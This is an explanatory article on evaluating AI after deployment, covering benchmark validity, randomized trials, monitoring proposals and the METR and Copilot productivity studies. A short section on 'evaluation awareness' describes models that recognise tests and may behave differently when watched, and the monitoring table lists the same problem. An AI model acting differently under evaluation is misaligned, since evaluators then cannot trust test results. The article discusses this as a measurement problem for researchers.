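# Measuring the real-world impact of AI after release

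## What tests before release measure, and what they leave out

AI evaluation means measuring what an AI system can do and what harm it might cause. Most of it happens before release. A company runs a new model through many tests, publishes some of the scores, and uses the results to help decide whether to sell the model and with what safeguards. Measurement after release, when people use the model at work, in classrooms and in their private lives, is a newer and less settled field. Researchers borrow methods from medicine and economics. They run trials on people's ordinary work, study records of conversations, survey workers, collect reports of accidents, and look for signs of AI in employment statistics.

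A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI system before release, usually on fixed tasks in a controlled setting. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare models.

### How a benchmark works

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a programming benchmark of 1,865 problems from 41 software projects. Each problem is based on a past change in which a project's developers fixed a fault or added a feature. The benchmark includes the code as it stood just before that change and the automatic checks that the developers wrote for it. The model under test receives the old code, a written description of the problem, a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the checks use. It must then produce a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.

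A computer then runs the checks, which the model has not seen. Some failed on the old code and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass, to make sure the patch hasn't broken something else. If the patch passes every check, the problem counts as solved, and the model's score is the percentage of problems it solves at the first attempt. The problems require substantial changes, averaging 107 lines across four files in the human developers' own solutions. In September 2025 the best model solved 43.6% of the 731 problems that Deng and colleagues had made public.

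Tests before release are useful because they are quick to repeat, give every model the same tasks, and can reveal problems before the public uses the model. Evaluators can also check for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make weapons. Companies act on the results. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses them to help decide what it can safely release.

A benchmark score is only as reliable as the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro to replace an older benchmark that had leaked into models' training data. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit in which staff and outside engineers judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public problems broken. Some checks rejected correct solutions because of details that the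 problem description never mentioned, and others accepted incomplete fixes. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, at least ten percentage points of that 80.3% must come from them, and it is hard to say what passing those problems shows.

This is a problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Programming ability is abstract, and a benchmark replaces it with something a computer can count. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only about half of the accompanying articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed.

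### What the tests leave out

Even a benchmark with no broken tasks would measure only how a model performs alone from a complete brief. As a result, benchmark scores alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evaluation gap".

Much of the gap between test scores and real-world results comes from how people use the system. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to three language models, the models named a relevant condition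 in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who used their usual methods at home, mostly internet search.

The conversations show where information was lost. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all the conversations, but many participants left it out of their answers. Neither medical exam questions on the same conditions nor simulated patients played by another language model predicted these failures. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may be better at getting people to describe their symptoms. The participants were also not ill, which may have made them less careful. Still, the drop from 95%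 to under 35% is very large, and testing the models alone could not have revealed it.

Test results also depend on the setting, even when no user is involved. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public problems in SWE-Bench Pro, but 15.7% of 276 problems from the private code of start-up companies. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of navigating company code. The models may also have been trained on some of the public code, although the team chose projects whose licences make that less likely. Whatever the reason, a firm with its own private code would have learned little from the public score. The team also rewrote the problem descriptions in both sets to remove ambiguity, so neither score measures how well a model can find out what the person making a request wants, which programmers often have to do.

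Tests before release also miss effects that build up over time. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) separates *first-order effects*, which concern the immediate output (such as whether an answer is accurate or offensive), from *second-order effects*, which are the consequences of people using the system, such as changed habits, skills or employment. Benchmarks measure first-order effects. A run ends when the last task is scored, so second-order effects have no time to accumulate. For example, a pupil who asks a chatbot for help with her homework every evening for a year may end up understanding more mathematics, or she may lose the habit of working through problems by herself. Either outcome is consistent with the model's score at release.

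AI affects some people who never use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made of a real person without her consent. The psychological and social harm falls on her, and little of it falls on the user or the company. She would not appear in a benchmark or in a study of users, and the study might well record the man who made the images as satisfied with the product.

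### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Some models can tell the two apart, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means perfectly separating tests from real conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the study's three families of commercial models (from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

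That measurement covers what models can recognise when asked, but not whether they notice a test unprompted and then act differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities, and another in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as before. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) because the model seemed to know it was being evaluated. So nobody can yet say how much this problem distorts published results. Evidence from real use is less affected because there is no test to recognise.

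### Working out what AI changed

Evidence from real use has its own difficulty, which is establishing cause and effect. If people who use AI get more done than people who don't, that comparison alone doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the AI.

Measuring AI's impact means estimating the *treatment effect*, which is a person's outcome with AI minus the outcome the same person would have had without it. Only one of these outcomes can be observed. If a clerk had an AI assistant last week, no amount of data can show how that week would have gone without it. Many AI researchers call this effect *uplift*. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that this word suggests an improvement, although the measured change can be zero or negative.

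In an invented example, an insurance company employs 200 clerks. Half are fast and close 50 claims a week unaided; the other half close 30. The company introduces an optional AI assistant that adds exactly four claims a week for everyone who uses it, and 80 of the fast clerks and 20 of the slow ones choose to use it. The users now close an average of 50 claims a week and the non-users 34. A manager who compares the two groups will conclude that the assistant adds 16 claims a week per user, when it adds only four. The other 12 come from *selection bias*, the error that arises when the people studied differ systematically from those the study is supposed to describe. The manager is using the non-users to estimate what the users would have done without the assistant, but most of the non-users are slow clerks and most of the users are fast ones. A survey about AI has the same flaw if mostly enthusiasts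 answer it.

Randomization deals with this. If the company tosses a coin to decide whether each clerk gets the assistant, both groups will have roughly the same mix of fast and slow clerks, patient and impatient ones, and clerks who differ in ways nobody thought to record. The group without the assistant then shows, on average, what the other group would have done without it. With an even split, the averages are 44 and 40, and the difference of four is the true effect. A study built this way is a *randomized controlled trial*, or RCT. It measures the average effect but not the effect on each clerk. The design can still fail, for instance if clerks in the control group quietly use a chatbot on their phones.

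Coin tosses rarely split the fast clerks evenly between the two groups. If 56 of them landed in the assistant's group of 100, the estimated effect would be 6.4 claims instead of four. A *95% confidence interval* is a range that allows for this kind of luck. In this example, the interval for an estimate of four would run from about one to about seven. The 95% means that if the company repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. If an interval excludes zero, luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the result. If it includes zero, AI may or may not have made a difference.

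In the medical trial, the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with AI, with an interval from 1.45 to 2.13. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the interval excludes it, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Benchmark scores can have intervals too, but Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16%. The results page for Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* does include intervals, and a score of 43.72% on its 730 problems has a margin of about 3.6 points either way. That margin accounts only for chance, and would be just as narrow if a third of the problems were broken.

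Researchers often can't assign access to an AI at random, because an employer or a government has already decided who gets it. One alternative, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change over time in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. For example, if the insurer gives the assistant to its Leeds office in spring but not to its York office, researchers can compare how the two offices' results change.

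| Claims closed per clerk per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds (assistant from spring) | 40 | 47 | +7 |
| York (no assistant) | 36 | 39 | +3 |

A before-and-after comparison in Leeds gives an estimate of seven, and a comparison of the two offices afterwards gives eight. Both are too high. York improved by three without the assistant, perhaps because the company simplified its claim form, and Leeds was ahead from the start. Subtracting York's improvement from Leeds's gives an estimate of four. This is right only if Leeds would also have improved by three without the assistant. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two offices' results rose and fell together in earlier months. Even if they did, if Leeds got the assistant because it had an ambitious new manager, the estimate will include the manager's effect as well as the AI's.

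A study can get all of this right and still mislead a reader who applies it too widely. *External validity* is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, tasks, settings and models. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which 68 students worked on written cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public did worse with AI, but both results may well be right. Medical students probably know better which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to reject, and the two trials also used different cases and scoring. Both trials provide little evidence about models released after they ended, and an AI trial can easily take longer to run and publish than a model stays in use.

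## Proposals for measuring AI in use

*Post-deployment monitoring* means any measurement of an AI system after it is in at least partial use. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed ways to do more of it, hoping to close the evaluation gap that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. They agree that testing before release is not enough, but disagree about how much to measure afterward. Some would measure only the system and its users, while others would also track its effects on jobs, schools and public life.

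### Connecting the records

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the information that governments lack into three kinds, using an earlier scheme by Stein and Dunlop. *Integration information* covers which businesses build products on which AI models, and which industries adopt them. *Usage information* covers what people do with those products. *Impact and incident information* covers the consequences, from a single accident to a change in employment.

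Different parties hold each of the three kinds of information. For example, the language-learning app Duolingo Max runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI can count how often the app calls the model, and Duolingo can see what learners type, but neither record shows whether anyone's Spanish has improved. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to link all three kinds and act on what they find. If usage records showed that many employers screen job applications with the same few AI systems, a regulator would know that a bias in one of them could exclude the same people from many jobs at once.

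Proposals for measuring AI in use follow the example of older industries. The US Food and Drug Administration combines reports from individual doctors with data on whole populations, and can add a warning to a drug or take it off the market. Accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, though Stein and colleagues note that this is true only in high-income countries.

They also expect linked data to show what AI causes, and suggest comparing regions' economic results with their use of AI. Linked records can help a government decide where to look for AI's effects, but they can't establish what those effects are. The regional comparison would suffer from selection bias, because prosperous regions may take up AI sooner.

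### Watching what people do with the output

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues start with users instead of company records. They want to measure second-order effects and the broader changes in society that may follow, such as productivity gains reshaping whole categories of jobs. Their main method is *field testing*, in which hundreds or thousands of people use an AI system for days or weeks under partly controlled conditions and describe what they did with its answers. This is less realistic than a field trial, in which people do their own work in its usual setting.

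Schwartz and colleagues propose combining field testing with *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Red teamers might discover that a chatbot gives dangerous advice after a long and unusual conversation. A field test could then measure how often ordinary users have such conversations.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) turns these ideas into a six-stage procedure named after the stages' initials. Its example is a hypothetical school system considering a chatbot.

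1. *Contextualize.* Evaluators ask teachers, school leaders and families what they hope for and what worries them. Here the worry is over-reliance, meaning that teachers and pupils might let the chatbot make decisions for them.
2. *Identify.* The evaluators choose behaviour that would reveal over-reliance, such as how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz, and plan how to observe it.
3. *Represent.* They run a trial with teachers of varying seniority and experience with AI. To limit selection bias, they may also recruit people who don't use AI and give their answers extra weight.
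4. *Compare.* They set the teachers' behaviour, the pupils' quiz results and the chatbot transcripts beside automated runs of the same scenarios.
5. *Learn.* They discuss the results with the people affected and write them up in plain language.
6. *Extend.* They keep monitoring the district, the schools, the classrooms and individual users, and revise the study when conditions change.

This procedure lets the people affected by the system decide what the study is about, but it doesn't remove the problem of construct validity. A teacher who checks fewer quizzes may be relying on the chatbot too much, or she may have learned that its quizzes are good. To tell these apart, the evaluators would also have to measure how many faulty quizzes reached the pupils.

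*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes an organisation that would run such studies on a large scale. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, focuses on what Waters calls *user entropy*: the variation in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and fit a system into their work. A benchmark removes this variation by giving every model the same prompts. FRAME's researchers want to measure it because it may determine whether a system succeeds in a particular workplace.

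One proposal is to give the same scenarios to a large panel of remote participants and to an automated script, which shows how the system performs under ideal conditions. Logs of the panel's sessions record whether people used the system or ignored it, how many steps they took, whether they overrode its advice and whether they went back to their old way of working. Human scorers and a language model then rate both sets of results by the same rules. A transport company might use the comparison to decide which parts of route planning can run automatically and where a dispatcher still has to check the result.

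The panel members would work on assigned tasks, some of them harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, so they would have less at stake than a dispatcher with real passengers. The three proposals also share a lead author, Reva Schwartz, and a contributor, Gabriella Waters, so agreement among the proposals is not independent support for the approach.

### Using laws that already exist

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) is for organisations that buy AI, especially US government agencies. It opens with a law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the AI product it was buying. The school, which had AI governance experts on staff, got the clause removed only in last-minute negotiations.

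Ho and colleagues compare common ways of evaluating AI and conclude that benchmarks, red teaming, audits and written impact assessments cannot show cause and effect. An audit might confirm that a hospital's diagnostic tool works as designed, but not that patients are healthier because of it. To measure such effects, they recommend pilots with randomized trials. They also recommend *quality assurance*, in which reviewers keep checking a system's work after an agency buys it. If the agency handles a random share of cases without the AI, reviewers can use those cases as a control group.

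Ho and colleagues argue that US law already gives agencies the authority to do all this. A 1993 law on government performance requires agencies to set goals and report results. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan studies of important programmes. Procurement rules let them test products before buying and make suppliers prove that quality is maintained. Ho and colleagues propose more rigorous evaluation where the stakes are higher, with yearly performance figures for every AI project, continuing quality checks for purchased systems and randomized trials for the most consequential uses.

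These laws have achieved little so far. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications that could affect people's rights, including facial recognition and the screening of travellers. None appears in its evaluation plan for 2025. The department also reported on a system that flags travellers and cargo as possible threats, and the system beat its target on every measure. The measures included the hours it was running and the value of drugs seized, but not how often it flagged innocent people. More recent White House guidance requires testing and monitoring of high-impact AI, but any new administration can withdraw it because it is not a statute.

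### What practitioners find difficult

The broadest survey of the problems is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The team held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The report puts total workshop attendance at over 250, but its counts for the three workshops (33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a larger meeting) add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team sorted passages from the 87 papers the same way. This produced six categories of monitoring, each with its own difficulties.

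| Category | What monitors ask | Difficulties raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Noticing gradual decline; finding reliable correct answers to check outputs against |
| Operational | Does it provide consistent service? | Gathering logs from many separate machines; counting human labour and other hidden costs |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Finding out who the users are, what they intend and how the system changes their behaviour |
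| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Detecting models that behave differently when watched |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Tracking breaches of the terms of service; keeping up with rules that change and vary by place |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Defining benefit; recording harm that is spread thinly over thousands of people |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers have neglected how people and AI systems affect each other. The counts can't establish this, because the team invited many of the participants and started its reading with papers chosen by its own staff. But in the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using chatbots did far worse than the same models did alone, which is an independent reason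 to think the subject needs more attention.

Other difficulties affect every category. The most basic is the lack of trusted standards. Practitioners often don't know what to measure, which tools to trust or what to do when they find a problem. A measure that suits one use may not suit another, and the same model can respond differently to the same request. Closer monitoring also intrudes more on users' privacy.

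A second group of difficulties concerns access to information. The company that makes a model often doesn't know what its customers do with it, and the customers can't see how the model works. An employer may not know which systems its staff use, because some staff use personal accounts. Companies have little reason to publish their failures, and they may regard useful data as a trade secret.

Suppliers add features faster than their customers can work out how to monitor them, and human reviewers can't keep up as the number of users grows. Monitoring also costs money and needs experts who are hard to hire. One participant complained that field studies can wait months for approval, even when they are exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects.

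Participants also warned that a measure tends to become unreliable once people start aiming at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Ho and colleagues describe this happening under the 1993 performance law, when agencies learned to set goals they were sure to meet.

Rao and colleagues don't try to solve these problems. They also leave open who should monitor, for what purpose and how often. One participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

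They also limit the scope to the AI system and whatever interacts with it directly, to keep the work manageable. This excludes the spread of AI, economic trends and indicators of the state of society, which are among the main things Schwartz and colleagues want to understand in *Reality Check*. The category of large-scale impacts makes this limit less clear but doesn't remove it. If pupils across a city used a chatbot for homework, monitoring in this sense could include their conversations with it, but not the city's mathematics results.

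### What has been tried

NIST tried out some of these methods in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, which Ho and colleagues summarise. The programme tested seven applications from five organisations. Some tasks were harmless substitutes for risky ones. For example, testers tried to get an application to reveal the plot of a television programme, which stood in for confidential information. The pilot involved 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and experts added more than 1,500 annotations to the results.

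The testers and the experts often disagreed. On one application, the field testers put the risk at 5.00 out of 10 and the experts at 3.58. On another, the red teamers put it at 2.24 and the experts at 3.52. NIST's team considers it a strength of the method that it reveals such differences. That may be right, since a user can notice a problem that an expert reading the transcript misses. But the gap could also mean that one group was judging badly, and there is no way to tell from the scores alone. With only 19 field testers, some of the difference could also be due to chance. The pilot showed that the methods can work together, but not that their results predict what happens in ordinary use. Ho and colleagues found no public evidence that NIST is pursuing the further rounds it had planned.

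A trial in Colorado provides stronger evidence for measuring AI in use. Martin, Ho and their colleagues worked with the state's labour department to test a generative AI assistant that helped staff establish the facts in benefits cases. When they used a randomized control group, they did not find the time savings they had expected. Yet results were better than the department's past performance and the staff liked the assistant, so a manager with only that information would probably have bought it.

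The trial does suggest that the assistant made decisions more consistent between reviewers, which could matter more than speed to people claiming benefits. Ho and colleagues give no margin of error in their summary, so the assistant could still have saved a modest amount of time. They are also reporting work that two of them did. Still, the case shows that a before-and-after comparison and a satisfaction survey can both make a product look successful when it doesn't deliver the main improvement it was meant to bring.

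Less has been done to put the other proposals into practice. In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues work through their classroom example but do not report a trial, and Schwartz and Waters describe FRAME's testing system as still in development. Several of the records that Stein and colleagues wanted to link already existed in 2024, including databases of AI incidents and a US Census Bureau survey of businesses. But linking them, the main point of the proposal, was still a recommendation.

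### Objections to measuring AI in use

One objection is that evidence from use comes too late. Investigating a harm can prevent the next one, but some harms would be unacceptable even once. For example, nobody should wait for an epidemic to find out whether a model could help someone start one.

None of these researchers proposes abandoning tests before release, and some of their methods can also be used at that stage. Schwartz and colleagues would also run field tests before release, in a protected environment. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, suggest *shadowing studies*, in which a system produces answers alongside real work but nobody acts on them. A hospital could compare a model's advice with its doctors' decisions for months without exposing patients to the model's mistakes, but the comparison would not show how doctors behave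 once they start relying on the advice.

Evidence about one model can also improve the tests for the next. Weidinger and colleagues, who called for an evaluation science in 2025, argue that comparing results from before and after release creates a feedback loop (quoted in Rao and colleagues). If a test missed a failure that later appeared in use, its designers can revise the test. This helps most with harms that are common but individually limited, such as bad advice or lost skills. It helps much less with a rare catastrophe, which might give no warning in ordinary use.

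The objection is strongest for *open-weight models*, whose makers publish the files needed to run them. A company that finds a serious fault in a model it runs itself can restrict or withdraw it. Once people have copied an open-weight model to their own computers, its maker can't recall the copies and often can't see how people use them. One workshop participant described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". For severe harms from these models, the decision before release matters most.

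Cost is a more practical objection. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues concede that studies of people are slower and more expensive than automated tests, and that many organisations couldn't sustain them alone. The US government also lacks resources for evaluation. The Treasury employs more than 100,000 people, but Ho and colleagues count fewer than five full-time staff dedicated to evaluation. Congress passed the Evidence Act without adopting an expert commission's proposal to let agencies reserve a small part of their programme budgets for evaluation.

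There are two main ways to limit the expense. FRAME's founders would have sponsors share the cost of common tests, so that each organisation doesn't have to build its own. Ho and colleagues would reserve the most demanding studies for the most consequential systems. They also suggest, without demonstrating it, that evaluation could speed up innovation, because buyers who know what works would adopt good products sooner. A simpler argument for evaluation is that failed purchases also cost money. The Colorado department learned from a trial that it shouldn't count on the expected time savings, which is much cheaper to learn before a full rollout than after.

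The hardest objection to answer is that findings from separate settings may not support general conclusions when combined. Each study has its own users, tasks and measures, so a hundred good local studies might still not show what AI is doing to education or employment. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge in *Reality Check* that even feedback from thousands of people doesn't automatically lead to conclusions about society.

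The later work proposes standardising part of each study to make results easier to compare. In *CIRCLE*, evaluators would use shared definitions and measures, so that two schools could compare their results on over-reliance. FRAME would repeat the same scenarios with different groups and systems. But standardising conflicts with the aim of letting local people decide what matters. A village school and a large city college may have good reasons to worry about different things, and a definition broad enough for both could miss what matters in each.

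Common measures also don't show which differences between places affect the results. Suppose over-reliance is high in one school and low in another. The cause could be the chatbot, the teachers' training, the pupils' ages or the time of year. Researchers would need many schools, and preferably some random variation in which schools got the chatbot, to separate these explanations.

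## Randomized trials of AI on people's own work

Randomized field trials measure how much AI improves people's performance on their own work. They randomly assign who may use AI, or which tasks people may use it for. Programming suits these trials because developers already divide their work into separate tasks and keep records of each one.

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates what AI models can do. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects contained over a million lines of code.

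Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use generative AI on each task. When it was allowed, they could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They typically recorded their screens, reported how long each task took and earned $150 an hour.

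The developers had to define each task before the coin toss. This matters because AI can increase the number of lines a person writes, or lead them to split one job into two, without getting more done. Becker and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing the time that tasks took:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative change in completion time means that AI saves time. For example, if tasks take 60 minutes without AI and 45 with it, the change is −25%. In the trial, developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), so a task that would have taken an hour took about 71 minutes.

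The raw averages differ by even more, 34%, but the tasks in the AI group were by chance slightly harder. The researchers corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts of difficulty. Other ways of calculating the effect also showed a slowdown. Still, the confidence interval only just excludes zero and there were only 16 developers, so the trial is better evidence that AI slowed these people down than of the size of the slowdown.

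Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting an average cut of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%. Although the developers misjudged AI's effect, they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their time forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect match.

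Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not explain this gap between belief and measurement. AI may have made the work easier without making it faster. Some of the developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter. The gap is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

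The screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code it wrote.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge the developers had picked up over years. The researchers treat this analysis as speculative because the trial was too small to test each explanation separately. Several of these conditions are unusual, so someone writing a small program from scratch might have saved a lot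 of time with the same tools.

The developers' optimism matters because nobody had to use AI. If they had known which tasks it would slow down, they could have done those tasks by hand and avoided the delay. The slowdown therefore depended partly on their own choices, which a test of the AI alone would not have shown.

### Why the follow-up failed

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results are an unreliable signal of how AI affects productivity.

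METR estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. It reports this as a "speedup of -18%", where the negative sign means less time. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

People have misread the double negative in opposite ways. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that the estimate for the original developers was "essentially unchanged", although it had moved from 19% more time to 18% less. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects posts that made the opposite mistake by claiming METR had demonstrated an 18% productivity boost. Both of METR's intervals include zero, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference. However, METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than its figures.

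Its main reason is that the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing. During 2025, many developers had started using *agents*, AI systems that can carry out many-step jobs with little supervision. More of them now refused to do half their work without AI, even for pay. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20.

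An invented example shows how this distorts the result. Suppose a group of developers have 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of the tasks and 60% on the other 40. The true average saving is 30%:

(60 × 10% + 40 × 60%) ÷ 100 = 30%

Now suppose the developers hold back half of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most. The trial has 80 tasks left, and it finds a smaller saving:

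(60 × 10% + 20 × 60%) ÷ 80 = 22.5%

Randomization can't correct this bias, because the developers choose which tasks to submit before the tasks are randomly assigned. The 22.5% estimate is correct for the 80 tasks in the trial but wrong for the developers' work as a whole. A larger trial would only narrow the interval around 22.5%. The same problem arises when some people don't join a trial at all, and Becker and colleagues had already noted that heavy AI users may have been less likely to join the first one.

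METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more, but both changed between the trials, so it can't separate their effects using the data.

Some developers left tasks unfinished when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of his no-AI tasks. This is a more serious problem than holding tasks back, because it happens after the coin toss and can make the two groups of tasks different. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest without AI, the average time for the remaining no-AI tasks would be too low, and AI would look less useful than it is.

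Agents also made it hard to record how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends five minutes giving instructions to an agent, works on something else for half an hour while it runs, and then spends ten minutes checking the result. The task took 45 minutes, but only 15 minutes of her attention. The 45-minute figure includes time she spent on other work, while the 15-minute figure leaves out any time she lost switching between the two tasks. METR judged this problem less severe overall than the missing people and tasks, but considers its time measurements unreliable for developers who run several agents at once.

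Even accurate task times might not be comparable between the two conditions, because the work itself may have differed. Some developers said that the quality of their code, or how much testing and documentation they added, depended on whether they had AI.

METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the new data suggest recent models speed developers up materially. Since both intervals include zero, that claim depends heavily on participants' own accounts, which the first trial showed can be unreliable. Their behaviour is better evidence, because people who turn down paid work to keep using a tool clearly value it, although they may value the ease more than the speed.

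### Three trials inside companies

Earlier trials with a simpler tool had found large gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023. Each company gave randomly chosen developers or teams access to GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool that suggested code as they typed. The manufacturer gave everyone access within about two months, in random order.

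The main outcome was the number of *pull requests* each developer completed per week. A pull request is a proposal to add code to a shared project, usually after a colleague reviews it. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot increased the number by about 26%, with a 95% interval from roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. The combined figure gives more weight to more precise estimates, so nearly two-thirds of it comes from Microsoft.

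The 26% applies to people who used Copilot because the company offered it. Many people with access didn't use it, and at Microsoft only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. To estimate the effect on users, Cui and colleagues used a method called *instrumental variables*. In an invented example, a company offers a tool to a random half of its staff, and 40% of them start using it. Output in that half rises by 10% compared with the other half, which is the gain a manager should expect from making the tool available. If the offer makes no difference to people who ignore it, the whole gain must come from the 40% who use the tool, so their average gain is 10% ÷ 0.4 = 25%.

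Cui and colleagues also tried a difference-in-differences comparison, which relies on when people chose to start using Copilot. Its combined estimate was only 6%, but its estimate for Accenture alone was 53%, compared with 18% from the randomized method. The randomized estimates are imprecise, so chance could explain part of these differences. Still, they are a reason for caution about studies that compare willing adopters with everyone else, which may overestimate or underestimate the effect.

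The evidence on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests from Copilot users. At Accenture, Copilot users' code was less likely to compile (convert into a program that a computer can run). Another trial at Accenture ended when the company laid off 42% of the participants. Its estimate was 39% *fewer* pull requests, but this was too uncertain to support much of a conclusion by itself. Including it would lower the combined estimate to 21%.

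### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

Saving time is rarely the main aim of AI in medicine. A tool can improve a clinician's decisions without affecting whether patients recover. Two studies of the same tool in Kenya measured these outcomes separately.

The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and complete a one-year internship. As an officer types notes, AI Consult sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which looks for mistakes. The tool shows a green tick if it finds none and a yellow bell for moderate concerns. For more serious concerns, it shows a red alert that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer still makes every decision.

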